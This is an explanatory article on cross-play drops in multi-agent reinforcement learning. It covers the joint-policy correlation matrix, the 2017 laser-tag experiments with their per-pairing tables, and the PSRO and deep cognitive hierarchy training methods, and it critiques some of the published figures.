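# Cross-play performance drops between independently trained competitive agents

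## Self-play, cross-play and how a performance drop is measured

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, very often a game they learn by playing one another. An agent trained this way may do well with the partners it trained with but badly with agents from a separate run of the same training programme. This fall in reward or win rate is called a cross-play drop.

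The drop matters because a deployed agent will mostly meet agents trained elsewhere. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of autonomous vehicles from different firms, which have to deal with one another in unfamiliar traffic every day. A good score with training partners is weak evidence of how an agent will perform with others. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a table for measuring the difference between the two, and researchers still use the same design in 2026.

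### Agents, training runs and self-play

At each step an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each possible action. An episode is one complete play of the game, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

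Chance affects the starting values of the agent's neural network, the actions the agent tries during training, and events inside the game. A computer generates all of this randomness from a starting number called the random seed, so changing only the seed will usually produce a somewhat different policy. A training run is one complete execution of the programme under one seed. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, average some of their learning curves over a hundred runs because a single run can be lucky or unlucky.

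The simplest way to train several agents at once is independent reinforcement learning, in which each learner uses a single-agent method and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Albrecht and colleagues explain that the probability of an action leading from one game state to another then depends on both the rules of the game and the other agents' policies. The environment therefore keeps changing while the other agents learn. When training ends, the learner's policy fits an environment containing those particular agents. Replacing them changes the environment, even though the rules of the game stay the same. Learning that fits the habits of particular partners in this way is called co-adaptation. Lanctot and colleagues describe it as overfitting, the machine-learning term for a model fitting its training data so closely that it does poorly on new data.

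Self-play is training in which an agent's opponents come from its own run. They may be copies of the agent, past versions of it, or other learners that started alongside it. Albrecht and colleagues point out that the literature uses the term loosely to mean that all agents use the same learning algorithm, and strictly to mean that one policy plays against itself. The strict kind can learn faster because a single policy collects every player's experience, but it requires a game in which the players have symmetrical roles. Cross-play is an evaluation that matches an agent with agents from other runs, which neither kind of self-play includes.

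### Games with one good answer and games with several

How much a change of partner should matter depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The usual example is rock-paper-scissors, scored +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In a general-sum game, the players' total reward can depend on how they play. A fully cooperative game, in which all players receive the same reward, is an extreme case.

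A best response is a policy that scores highest on average against a fixed opponent. There can be several. Against someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, every policy is a best response, since all of them average zero. When each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, and none of them can gain by changing policy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of a policy is how much it loses, relative to equilibrium play, against a best response to it.

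Many games have more than one equilibrium. In a small cooperative textbook game, two players each choose A or B, and both receive 10 if their choices match and nothing if they don't. The game has three equilibria: both players choose A, both choose B, or both toss a fair coin, which gives them an average of only 5. Suppose one training run settles on A and another on B. Each run has solved the game perfectly, but if player 1 from the first run is paired with player 2 from the second, both receive nothing. A and B are conventions, which are ways to coordinate that work only if the other player follows them too.

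Hu and colleagues built a slightly larger version, in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they get 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine better levers and earn the full point with their own partner. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so a second run may settle on a different one. If each run picks among the nine at random, two strangers match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The best plan for strangers is the lever worth 0.9, because it is the only one that both can single out, but training purely for the highest self-play score would never choose it.

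This particular problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games. All the equilibria give a player the same expected return, so that return does not drop if two runs settle on different ones.

### The joint-policy correlation matrix

Lanctot and colleagues run the same experiment D times, changing only the seed. Each run trains two policies together, one for player 1 and one for player 2. After training, the researchers pair every player 1 with every player 2 and record the results in a D-by-D table called the joint-policy correlation (JPC) matrix. The row shows which run produced player 1, and the column shows which run produced player 2. Each cell contains the sum of the two players' returns, averaged over 100 episodes. The diagonal cells contain the results for pairs that trained together, and the other cells contain the results for pairs from different runs.

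Here is an invented example with three runs.

| | Player 2 from run 1 | Player 2 from run 2 | Player 2 from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 from run 1** | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| **Player 1 from run 2** | 10 | 22 | 7 |
| **Player 1 from run 3** | 8 | 8 | 18 |

The summary figure is the average proportional loss:

average proportional loss = (diagonal mean − off-diagonal mean) / diagonal mean

The diagonal cells are 20, 22 and 18, with a mean of 20. The six other cells add up to 48, with a mean of 8. The loss is (20 − 8) / 20 = 0.6, so agents that trained separately earn 60 percent less than agents that trained together. This is within the range of 34 to 72 percent that independent learners lost in the 2017 laser-tag experiments.

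All nine cells use the same game rules, learning algorithm and amount of training. Along the top row, player 1 also stays the same, and only its partner changes. Its score falls from 20 to 9 to 6. A general lack of skill in player 1 cannot explain this, because the same policy scored 20 in the first cell. The columns provide a check on whether the new partners are simply poor players. Player 2 from run 3 scores 18 with its own partner, so it is evidently competent. Along the diagonal, the seed varies, but the two players in each cell were trained together. The spread from 18 to 22 therefore gives an idea of how much runs differ when no player has an unfamiliar partner.

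Matching cells on opposite sides of the diagonal come from different pairs of policies. The 9 in the top row comes from player 1 of run 1 and player 2 of run 2, while the 10 in the first column comes from player 1 of run 2 and player 2 of run 1. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) average the two scores into one cross-play score for each pair of runs.

Every policy carries the same weight in both means, because it appears once on the diagonal and D − 1 times off it. If each policy contributed a fixed number of points to the total regardless of which policy it played with, the two means would be equal and the loss would be zero, however good or bad the individual runs were. A positive loss must therefore come from the combination of players.

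Uneven skill can also produce such a loss, though co-adaptation is the more obvious explanation. Wolski and colleagues trained eight runs for each of several versions of a cooperative learning programme, and in one version three of the eight runs were noticeably weaker than the rest. The weak runs appear in three of the eight diagonal cells but in 36 of the 56 off-diagonal cells. If one weak player is enough to spoil a pair's score, the off-diagonal mean will fall further than the diagonal mean, even if no two runs disagree about any convention. The researchers discard versions whose average self-play score is too low, but this does not remove a few weak runs from an otherwise competent version, so the individual cells are worth checking before relying on the average.

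The number of cells also makes the evidence look larger than it is. Eight runs yield 56 off-diagonal cells, but each policy appears in seven of them, so the cells are not independent. The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume independence. Wolski and colleagues restore it by letting each run enter only one cross-pairing within a version, which leaves fewer pairings. They also find that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, and a small number of runs can miss a cluster entirely. Playing more episodes in each cell makes that cell more precise but solves neither problem. Both require more runs, and a single run in their study took up to nine hours on a graphics processor.

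### Ratios, differences and what a zero means

Wolski and colleagues report the difference between the matrix's diagonal and off-diagonal means rather than the ratio. In the three-run example, this difference is 12 points. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) applies the same design to driving agents, with five seeds and all 25 pairings, and compares success rates on and off the diagonal. A difference keeps the units of the game, but a ratio allows comparison between games with different scoring, which is presumably its appeal in experiments that cover several maps or tasks.

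The ratio needs a diagonal mean that is safely above zero. Lanctot and colleagues introduce it for symmetric two-player games with non-negative rewards, where the diagonal mean cannot be negative. With negative rewards, the ratio can mislead. If partners average −10 and strangers −16, the strangers have done worse, but the formula gives −0.6, which reads as an improvement. In a zero-sum game, the two returns in every cell add up to zero, so the diagonal mean is zero and the ratio is undefined.

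A loss of zero also doesn't show that agents play well. Two agents that act at random do as badly with each other as with anyone else's random agents. In the lever game, self-play agents have an expected diagonal of 1 and an expected off-diagonal of 0.11, a loss of about 0.89, while agents that always pull the 0.9 lever have a loss of zero. Agents that pull the 0.9 lever are much better partners for strangers but slightly worse partners for each other, and readers need both means as well as the ratio to see this.

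### More than two players, and players with different roles

For larger games Lanctot and colleagues give each player a table of its own. With n players and d runs, any of the d runs can supply any of the n players, so each player's table has d^n cells (d multiplied by itself n times). Only d of them are diagonal cells, in which all the players come from the same run. The other d^n − d are off the diagonal. Player i's loss then has the same form as before:

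loss for player i = (player i's diagonal mean − player i's off-diagonal mean) / player i's diagonal mean

With four players and five runs, each table has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 cells, and 620 of them are off the diagonal. One of these might hold player 4's average return when player 1 comes from the first run, player 2 from the fourth, and players 3 and 4 both from the third. At 100 episodes per cell, testing every combination would take 62,500 episodes, and doubling the number of runs would multiply that by 16. Lanctot and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the off-diagonal mean from a sample of cells, with a sample size that grows only in proportion to the number of runs.

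Unlike in the two-player case, an off-diagonal cell here can include players who trained together, as players 3 and 4 did in the cell just described. Only 120 of the 620 off-diagonal cells have four players from four different runs, and the other 500 contain at least two players from the same run. An average over all 620 mixes groups in which no two players trained together with groups that have a single newcomer, which may be quite different situations for the agents. A researcher interested in one of these situations should sample those cells separately.

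The separate tables matter most in asymmetric games, in which the players have different roles, actions or rewards. Suppose that two players each average a return of 10 with their training partners, but with unfamiliar partners the first averages 9 and the second 4. Their losses are 0.1 and 0.6. Adding the returns together gives a fall from 20 to 13, or a loss of 0.35, which matches neither player's loss. If instead the first player rose to 14 and the second fell to 6, the total would stay at 20 and the combined loss would be zero, even though the second player had lost 40 percent of its return. Lanctot and colleagues see no clear way to merge such figures into one, and recommend a vector that lists one loss for each player.

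## The 2017 laser-tag experiment

Researchers studying coevolution had encountered this kind of overfitting before 2017. A coevolutionary algorithm keeps a population of game-playing strategies, scores each one by its results against others in the population, and builds the next generation from the high scorers. Nobody has to define good play in advance, but Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis pointed out in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (2006) that the opponents used for scoring change whenever the population does, which can prevent reliable progress. A strategy can lose a useful skill while no current opponent requires it, and need it again later. Samothrakis and Lucas (2011) questioned what the end product of a coevolutionary run can achieve in games where strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Lanctot and colleagues cite the 2006 paper among several studies of learning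 cycles and overfitting to the current population, and their own experiment measured the overfitting in agents with neural networks.

### The game and the learners

Two agents play laser tag on a grid with walls. An agent can turn, step in any of four directions, move forward and turn in a single action, stand still, or fire a light beam straight ahead. Both agents act at the same time, and the game resolves their actions in random order. An agent earns 1 point for hitting its opponent twice, and the opponent then immediately reappears at one of a few spawn points. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

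Each of the two agents sees only part of the map, up to 17 cells ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, as a colour image of 21 by 20 cells. It therefore can't see an opponent approaching from behind until the opponent is two cells away.

Lanctot and colleagues trained the agents with Reactor, which at the time held the best results on Atari video games, a common test of reinforcement learning. Reactor trains one part of a network to choose actions and another to estimate how much reward will follow, and it reuses stored experience from earlier in training. The two agents in a run learned independently and shared no network weights. Each agent's network included a layer that carries information from one step to the next, so the agent could in principle adjust to an opponent's style during an episode. But each agent trained with only one partner, so it had little occasion to learn how to deal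 with different styles.

The researchers repeated the training with five seeds, so the matrix for each map has 25 cells. They ran 100 test episodes for each cell, or 2,500 per map. They used the same procedure for two other gridworld games. In gathering, agents can't tag each other and collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back at a fixed rate. In pathfind, each agent has a destination, and both receive 1 point when both have arrived.

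### Scores with training partners and with strangers

The table gives the mean total return of the two players and, in the last column, the average proportional loss.

| Game and map | Map size in cells | Players trained together | Players trained separately | Printed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 7 × 7 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 0.342 |
| Laser tag, small3 | 14 × 7 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 0.625 |
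| Laser tag, small4 | 20 × 12 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 0.717 |
| Gathering, field | 42 × 21 | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.003 |
| Pathfind, merge | 21 × 11 | 108.73 | 106.32 | 0.022 |

The printed loss of 0.625 for small3 doesn't match its two means, which give (23.06 − 9.06) / 23.06 = 0.607. The final conference version by Lanctot and colleagues has the same three numbers, so the mismatch isn't limited to an early draft. The loss printed in the same row for the remedy they tested doesn't match its means either. With either value for independent learners, small3's loss is still between those of the other two laser-tag maps.

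The losses in laser tag are large. On small4, separately trained agents paired together score less than a third of the total that training partners score, although all the agents had the same algorithm and training conditions. The same learner, tested in the same way, loses almost nothing in gathering and pathfind. This rules out the idea that any two separately trained networks will do badly together, or that the testing procedure lowers the scores.

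Lanctot and colleagues suggest that gathering and pathfind show no loss because they require no coordination, so the agents' policies are independent of each other. That is plausible for gathering, where an agent can pick apples without attending to the other. But the total is a rather insensitive measure there, because both agents draw on the same supply of apples. If one picks fewer with an unfamiliar partner, the other may find more, so the total could stay near 147 even if the division between the players changed a good deal.

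The explanation fits pathfind less well. An agent that arrives alone earns nothing, so each depends on the other to finish. On the map in Lanctot and colleagues' appendix, the two routes also join in three places, where the agents have to pass through the same cells. But both travel from left to right, and neither has to predict which way the other will turn. The agents need no shared convention, because a partner from any run is good enough if it heads for its own destination at a reasonable pace.

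In laser tag, by contrast, an agent can score only by hitting its opponent. Every point therefore depends on where the opponent goes and how it moves, which can differ between training runs.

### The individual pairings

Results varied a lot between pairs, which the averages don't show. Lanctot and colleagues numbered the runs from 0 to 4 and obtained the following totals on small2, the smallest map. Bold marks the players that trained together.

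| small2 | Player 2, run 0 | Player 2, run 1 | Player 2, run 2 | Player 2, run 3 | Player 2, run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, run 0 | **30.7** | 30.9 | 23.9 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Player 1, run 1 | 29.9 | **30.8** | 17.8 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| Player 1, run 2 | 14.6 | 12.9 | **30.3** | 7.3 | 23.8 |
| Player 1, run 3 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 27.6 | **30.6** | 26.2 |
| Player 1, run 4 | 25.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 | 5.3 | **29.8** |

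The five pairs of agents that trained together score between 29.8 and 30.8, so the runs look interchangeable by those scores alone. The twenty pairs from different runs score between 3.7 and 31.7, and two of them do slightly better than any pair that trained together. Because the scores vary so much, the average loss of 34 percent is a poor description of a typical pairing.

Player 2 from run 3 accounts for many of the worst results. It reaches 30.6 with its own partner but averages only 6.8 with the four strangers. Without its column, the loss on small2 would be about 23 percent. Its training partner, player 1 from run 3, averages 28.2 with strangers, the best of all the player 1 policies, even though the two learned together in the same game for the same length of time. Lanctot and colleagues write that an independently trained policy can expect to lose 34.2 percent of its reward with another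 such policy. That is true as an average over policies, but it poorly predicts the loss for either player from run 3.

On small4, the largest laser-tag map, most strangers do badly.

| small4 | Player 2, run 0 | Player 2, run 1 | Player 2, run 2 | Player 2, run 3 | Player 2, run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, run 0 | **23.0** | 2.9 | 18.5 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Player 1, run 1 | 12.2 | **18.2** | 11.3 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
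| Player 1, run 2 | 18.2 | 2.3 | **20.0** | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Player 1, run 3 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | **20.5** | 4.7 |
| Player 1, run 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 | **19.2** |

Runs 0 and 2 are the exception, as their players score 18.5 and 18.2 when they swap partners, nearly as much as with the partners they trained with. They also get similar results with players from the other runs. For example, player 1 from run 1 scores 12.2 with player 2 from run 0 and 11.3 with player 2 from run 2, and player 1 from run 4 scores 0.5 and 0.6 with the same two. These two seeds seem to have led to much the same way of playing, while the other three led to different play. Without the two swaps between runs 0 and 2, the mean for the remaining eighteen pairs from different runs is 4.3.

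Five runs per map is a small sample, and the twenty pairings of agents from different runs are not independent. Still, no single run explains the gap between the two maps. Leaving out each run in turn gives losses between 29 and 39 percent on small2 and between 63 and 79 percent on small4. The finding that the loss is much larger on small4 is more reliable than the exact figures of 34.2 and 71.7 percent.

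### Limited sight and larger maps

Lanctot and colleagues conclude from the three maps that the loss becomes more severe as the agents see less of the game. If we ignore the walls and assume that an agent is equally likely to stand in any cell and face any of the four directions, it sees on average roughly 80 percent of small2, 71 percent of small3 and 57 percent of small4. The loss does rise as this share falls.

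But the researchers changed the map, not the field of view, and the maps differ in several ways. The small4 map has 240 cells and seven spawn points, compared with 49 cells and four spawn points in small2, and its walls are arranged differently. On a larger map, agents have to travel farther to find each other and have more places to wait and routes to patrol, so separate training runs can diverge in more ways. Training partners' scores also fall from 30.44 to 20.15 on the larger maps, which suggests that tagging is harder there. Any of these changes could raise the loss even if the agents could see the whole map.

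The gathering map is also evidence against a simple link between sight and loss. By the same calculation, an agent sees only about 28 percent of that map, yet the loss is 0.3 percent. Limited sight evidently does no harm when the agents have nothing to coordinate. It may still increase the loss in laser tag, where an agent that can't see its opponent has to guess where the opponent will be, and training with one partner teaches it to guess in a way that suits that partner. But on small2 the agents see most of the map and still lose a third of their total, so hidden information can hardly explain all of the loss.

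A direct test would train agents with different fields of view on the same map. Field of view is an ordinary setting in such games. *MAESTRO* (2023), a paper on designing training environments for several agents, includes a laser-tag game based partly on the 2017 one. Agents in the *MAESTRO* game see only a 5-by-5 area in front of them.

### Fewer tags, not lost matches

Each cell adds the two players' rewards together, so a loss of 72 percent doesn't show that agents were beaten by unfamiliar opponents. An agent gets 1 point for a tag, and Lanctot and colleagues state no penalty for being hit, which is consistent with the non-negative rewards they assume for their loss measure. The total in each cell is therefore the average number of tags per episode, counting both players' tags.

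Each cell contains the two agents' combined tags, so a lower number means that they made fewer tags between them. If one agent beat a stranger by 30 tags to none, the cell would contain 30, about the same as for training partners on small2 that made 15 tags each. On small2, training partners make a tag about every 33 steps and strangers about every 50. On small4, training partners make one every 50 steps and strangers every 175. The pair with the fewest tags on small4, player 1 from run 4 and player 2 from run 0, makes one tag every two episodes, or 2,000 steps.

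The total reward can fall in this way because the 2017 game is general-sum, meaning both agents can do well or badly in the same episode. Lanctot and colleagues describe the setting as a mixture of cooperation and competition. In the *MAESTRO* version, the tagger gains 1 point and its opponent loses 1 before the round restarts, so the game is zero-sum and the total could not fall.

One of two plausible explanations for the missing tags is that the agents are less skilled against strangers. Each agent learned to find, aim at and dodge one particular opponent, so it may look in the wrong place or fire too late when a different opponent moves differently. This would be ordinary overfitting, which could occur in a purely competitive game. But it would explain the lower total only if aim suffers more than dodging, because an agent that is easier to hit gives its opponent extra points.

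Alternatively, the training partners may have learned a pattern of play that earned both of them points but breaks down when one of them is replaced. Suppose that both agents in one run head for the middle of the map after every tag. They meet quickly, one tags the other, the loser reappears at a spawn point, and they meet again. In another run, the agents might meet along the left-hand wall. Each pair makes plenty of tags, but an agent that waits in the middle and one that waits by the wall make very few when paired together. This could happen even if each agent maximizes only its own score, because an agent can only earn points near its opponent, and being hit twice just sends it to a spawn point. The meeting place would be a convention, like the choice between equally good levers in the game of Hu and colleagues, even though the agents shoot at each other there.

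The published totals are suggestive but not conclusive. Weakness alone doesn't easily explain the results of player 2 from run 3 on small2, because four capable opponents should have scored many points against a weak player. Instead, the totals fell to between 3.7 and 11.0, so its opponents scored very little too. It may go to places where opponents it didn't train with never look. But the totals would look the same if it got stuck behind a wall, or moved in a way that only its partner had learned to hit.

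The similarity of runs 0 and 2 on small4 also fits both explanations. If the agents in both runs settled on the same meeting places, swapping partners would reduce performance only slightly. The drop would also be small if the two runs just produced opponents that move similarly, because each agent would have trained against an opponent much like the one it met in the test.

Lanctot and colleagues call their gridworlds coordination games. They published example videos of agents trained with DQN, another learning algorithm, on small2 and small3, and labelled the videos of training partners "coordination" and those of strangers "miscoordination". These terms suit a broken pattern better than a loss of skill. However, one reviewer of the paper called the tests "two player competitive games" and complained that none were collaborative. Another took the matrices to show that independent learners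 earn far less against new behaviour, which is closer to a failure of skill.

### How to tell lost skill from a lost pattern

Separate returns for each player would be the easiest addition, since the game already records them. Lanctot and colleagues report only the totals for laser tag. Suppose that two agents trained together on small4 make about ten tags each. If one of them still makes ten against an unfamiliar opponent that makes none, it can still hit unfamiliar opponents, and only its opponent is struggling. If both agents make only two or three tags in nearly every new pairing, a lost pattern becomes a more likely explanation, although two agents that both aim badly at unfamiliar opponents would produce the same result.

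How the tags are divided between training partners also matters. If one agent made 19 of a total of 20 tags, the drop could mean that a strong agent has lost an unusually easy target. That co-adaptation would benefit only one of the two players.

Having all ten policies from the five runs play against the same third agent would test their skill more directly. This agent could be a simple program that wanders around the map and fires at whatever it sees, because such a program has no habitual meeting place and has never trained with anyone. An agent from a sixth run would be a worse choice because it might have a convention of its own. A new agent trained only against the simple program would show what a good score is. If the old policies tagged the program almost as often as the new agent did, they could clearly hit an unfamiliar opponent, and their failures with one another would need another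 explanation. If they tagged it rarely, the case for a loss of skill would be strong.

Lanctot and colleagues used fixed opponents of this kind in the same paper, but only for poker, where they tested their agents against players that acted at random and players produced by an established method for computing near-equilibrium strategies. The gridworld agents played only with their own partners and their counterparts from other runs.

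The number of tags can also be split into two factors:

tags per episode = encounters per episode × tags per encounter

An encounter could be defined as any stretch of play in which at least one agent has the other in view. If the agents are bad at fighting opponents they didn't train with, they should meet about as often as before but make fewer tags per encounter. If they have lost a shared meeting place, they should meet less often but tag each other at about the usual rate when they do. Both problems may well occur together, and this calculation would give the size of each using only recordings of the test episodes, with no further training.

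A researcher could also train new runs with a 1-point penalty for the tagged agent, so that frequent meetings would bring the pair no joint profit. The two returns would always sum to zero, so the researcher would have to count tags instead. If agents from separate runs still made far fewer tags than training partners, a mutually profitable arrangement could not be the reason.

None of this requires much computing by current standards. OpenSpiel, an open-source library for research on games, includes a laser-tag game in its *Available games* catalogue, in which agents see part of a grid and tag each other with beams. Anyone comparing results with the 2017 experiment would first have to match the game's maps, rewards and field of view to the original ones.

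## Training against many opponents in laser tag

Each agent in the 2017 experiment trained with a single partner, so an obvious remedy is to train it with many. Lanctot and colleagues tried this on the same maps in the same paper. They reported that agents paired across separate runs then scored 5 to 15 percent less than agents that had trained together, compared with 34 to 72 percent less for independent learners.

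The difficulty is deciding which opponents an agent should train against, and how often. An agent will overfit to the latest version of its opponent if it faces only that version, but if it faces all past versions equally often, it will spend much of its training beating early ones that could hardly play.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues call their general procedure policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is any routine that finds a good response to given opponents. PSRO builds up a set of policies for each player and treats the choice of a policy from the set as a single move in a smaller game. With two players, it works as follows:

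1. Start with one policy for each player. Lanctot and colleagues used one that picks every action at random.
2. Play each of player 1's policies against each of player 2's, and record the average returns in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to compute a probability distribution over each player's policies, called a meta-strategy.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning. Before every episode, draw an opponent from the other player's meta-strategy. Only the new policy learns.
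5. Add the new policies to the sets and return to step 2.

The payoff table looks like a JPC matrix, but its rows and columns are policies from the same run, and the algorithm uses it during training, whereas a JPC matrix compares finished runs.

Unlike in independent learning, the opponents in step 4 don't change, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem and can use any single-agent method. The result is only an approximate best response, because a neural network rarely finds the exact one. The learner isn't told which opponent it has drawn, so it has to play in a way that works against all of them on average, or work out during the episode which one it is facing and adjust.

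### Four older methods as special cases

Several older methods follow the same loop and differ only in the meta-strategy. The table shows how often the learner plays against each of the opponent's K finished policies and the one still in training.

| Method | Finished policies, oldest to newest | Policy still in training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 0, 0, …, 0 | 1 |
| Iterated best response | 0, 0, …, 1 | 0 |
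| Fictitious play | 1/K each | 0 |
| Double oracle | Nash equilibrium of the payoff table | 0 |

Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with a policy that always plays rock. Under iterated best response, each player learns the best response to the opponent's newest policy, so both switch to paper, then scissors, then rock again, and repeat this cycle forever.

In fictitious play, each player adds the best response to the average of the opponent's strategies so far. The players also add paper first, which makes the opponent's set half rock and half paper. Paper is still the best response, scoring 0.5 on average while scissors breaks even, so they add paper again. These repeats gradually bring the mixture close to one third each of rock, paper and scissors.

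Double oracle reaches the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors in two rounds. If both players start with only rock, they first add paper, the best response to rock. The equilibrium of the payoff table is then to play paper every time, so they add scissors, the best response to paper. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no new policy can improve on it.

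In two-player games, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium, but in the worst case it has to add every possible strategy first, as it did here. That is impossible in laser tag, where agents choose from several actions at each of 1,000 steps. Researchers have to stop after a limited number of policies and hope these cover most of what an unfamiliar opponent might do.

### Some probability for every policy

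An equilibrium of the payoff table often gives many policies a probability of zero, and Lanctot and colleagues see two problems with this. A general-sum game, or one with more than two players, may have several equilibria, and a learner that trains against one of them overfits to it. In a two-player zero-sum game, the learner never visits situations that equilibrium players avoid, but an unfamiliar opponent who plays badly may lead it into them.

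They therefore keep a minimum probability on every policy. A player with K trained policies and the random starting policy meets each of them with a probability of at least

γ / (K + 1)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. A value of 0.4 worked best in their poker experiments for getting close to an equilibrium. With ten trained policies, it guarantees each of the eleven about 3.6 percent of the episodes. The other 60 percent go wherever the payoffs point.

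Lanctot and colleagues tested three ways to distribute the rest, including a new one called projected replicator dynamics. It borrows an equation from evolutionary biology:

rate of change of a policy's probability = its probability × (its payoff − the average payoff of the mixture)

As in natural selection, policies that do better than the mixture's average become more common and the others become rarer. Whenever a policy's probability would fall below the minimum, the algorithm moves the whole mixture to the nearest one in which every policy meets the minimum. This keeps rare policies in the mixture, which the usual versions of the equation do by adding random mutations.

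### Deep cognitive hierarchies

PSRO as described is slow because it trains policies one at a time, and each new policy may have to relearn walking, turning and aiming. The payoff table also grows quickly with the number of players. With ten policies per player, it has 100 cells for two players and 10,000 for four.

For laser tag, Lanctot and colleagues used a parallel version called deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH). The researcher fixes the number of levels in advance, and separate processes train one policy for each player at each level, all at the same time. Level 0 is the random policy and needs no training. A policy at level 3 trains against a mixture of the opponent's policies from levels 0 to 3, so it also meets an opponent that is still learning. Every process regularly saves its policy and mixture to a shared disk and loads the latest copies of the others. The name refers to a model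 of human reasoning by the economists Camerer, Ho and Chong, in which people at each level respond to a mixture of people who think fewer steps ahead.

DCH doesn't use the payoff table. Each process estimates how good the policies in its mixture are from the episodes it plays, and each episode only provides information about the policy drawn for it. The minimum probability therefore also helps keep the estimates current, since a policy that was never drawn would never get a new one. DCH is faster than PSRO but less exact, because the processes always work with slightly outdated copies of one another.

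With two players and ten levels, a single run trains twenty policies. An independent run trains two.

### Results with ten levels

For the main comparison, each player used its full level-10 mixture, including the random policy. The table shows the mean total return of the two players. The last column gives the independent learners' result for strangers.

| Game and map | DCH, trained together | DCH, trained separately | Printed DCH loss | Independent learners, trained separately |
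|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 28.20 | 26.63 | 0.055 | 20.03 |
| Laser tag, small3 | 27.00 | 23.45 | 0.082 | 9.06 |
| Laser tag, small4 | 18.72 | 15.90 | 0.150 | 5.71 |
| Gathering, field | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.007 | 146.89 |
| Pathfind, merge | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 | 106.32 |

On small4, agents from separate runs make 15.90 tags in total when trained with DCH, up from 5.71 with independent learning. That is one tag every 63 steps instead of one every 175. On small3, DCH agents from separate runs make slightly more tags than independent learners made with their own training partners.

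Lanctot and colleagues report that DCH reduces the loss by 28.7 percent on small2 and 56.7 percent on small4. These are percentage points, so on small2 the loss falls from 34.2 to 5.5 percent. The reductions are about 84 percent of the original loss on small2 and 79 percent on small4. They also say that the reduction grows with map size. This is true in percentage points, because the independent learners' loss was larger on small4, but DCH removes a slightly smaller share of the loss there.

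The small3 row contains another misprint. Its two DCH means give a loss of (27.00 − 23.45) / 27.00 = 0.131, not the printed 0.082. If we recalculate the independent learners' loss from their means as well, DCH lowers the loss from 0.607 to 0.131, a 78 percent reduction. The reduction is also large, at 87 percent, if we use the printed losses.

DCH did not help in gathering and pathfind, where independent learners lost almost nothing when they changed partners. When paired with strangers, agents trained with DCH scored about 6 percent lower than independent learners in gathering and 14 percent lower in pathfind. In pathfind, DCH looks successful if judged only by the loss from changing partners, which fell from 0.022 to below zero, but its mean scores with training partners and with strangers were both lower than either mean for independent learners.

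The random policy in the mixture may be part of the reason. In pathfind, one player moving at random holds up the other too. In gathering, the other player can still pick apples, and the loss is smaller. The same handicap presumably applies in laser tag, where training partners' totals fall by about 7 percent on small2 and small4. But on small3 they rise by 17 percent, so training against many opponents may have made those agents better in general.

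### Fewer levels, and the top policy alone

On small4, Lanctot and colleagues also tested fewer levels. The loss was 0.246 with three, 0.156 with five and 0.150 with ten. Three levels therefore removed about two thirds of the independent learners' loss, and five removed nearly as much as ten with half as many policies to train.

They then tested the level-10 policies on their own and found losses of 0.147 on small2, 0.27 on small3 and 0.118 on small4. Lanctot and colleagues write that these losses are larger than the mixture's and that this shows the importance of the meta-strategy. The comparison holds for small2 and small3, even with the corrected figure for small3. But on small4 the loss was smaller without the mixture, at 0.118 against 0.150.

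A gap of three points is too small to show that mixing does harm on small4, because leaving out a single run changed the independent learners' loss on that map by more than that. But the result undercuts the general statement. The three maps together suggest that most of the benefit comes from training against a mixture rather than from playing a mixture, which would help anyone who wants to deploy a single agent. On small2, the top policy alone achieves about two thirds of the full reduction, and on small4 it achieves all of it.

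### Why more opponents might help

These results don't show whether independent learners lost skill against unfamiliar opponents or lost a pattern of play they shared with their training partners. Training against many opponents should help with both. An agent that has practiced aiming at many kinds of opponents is less likely to miss a new one, and it has to learn to search if its opponents don't all go to the same meeting place.

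Besides adding opponents, DCH starts every run with the same random policy at level 0. The level-1 policies in all runs therefore learn to beat much the same opponent, and policies at each higher level face similar mixtures. Two independent learners have no such shared starting point and can drift together into habits that no other pair has. Agents from separate DCH runs may do well against each other partly because they are similar. If so, they could still do badly against agents from a different training programme. Iterated best response from the same random policy would help separate the effect of the shared start from that of more opponents, because it gives each policy only one opponent at a time. Lanctot and colleagues compared DCH only with independent learners on these maps.

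A shared starting point can't prevent every clash of conventions, though. In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, a player whose partner chooses at random scores 0.1 on average by pulling any of the nine better levers and 0.09 by pulling the tenth. Any of the nine is therefore a best response, and separate runs would still pick different ones. The large improvement in laser tag suggests that good play there depends less on arbitrary choices, or that the agents adjust to a new partner during the 1,000 steps of an episode, which is impossible in the one-move lever game.

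Lanctot and colleagues compare the effect to regularization, the machine-learning term for measures against overfitting. They cite similar observations in other work from 2017, including experiments that trained simulated robots against an ensemble of opponents.

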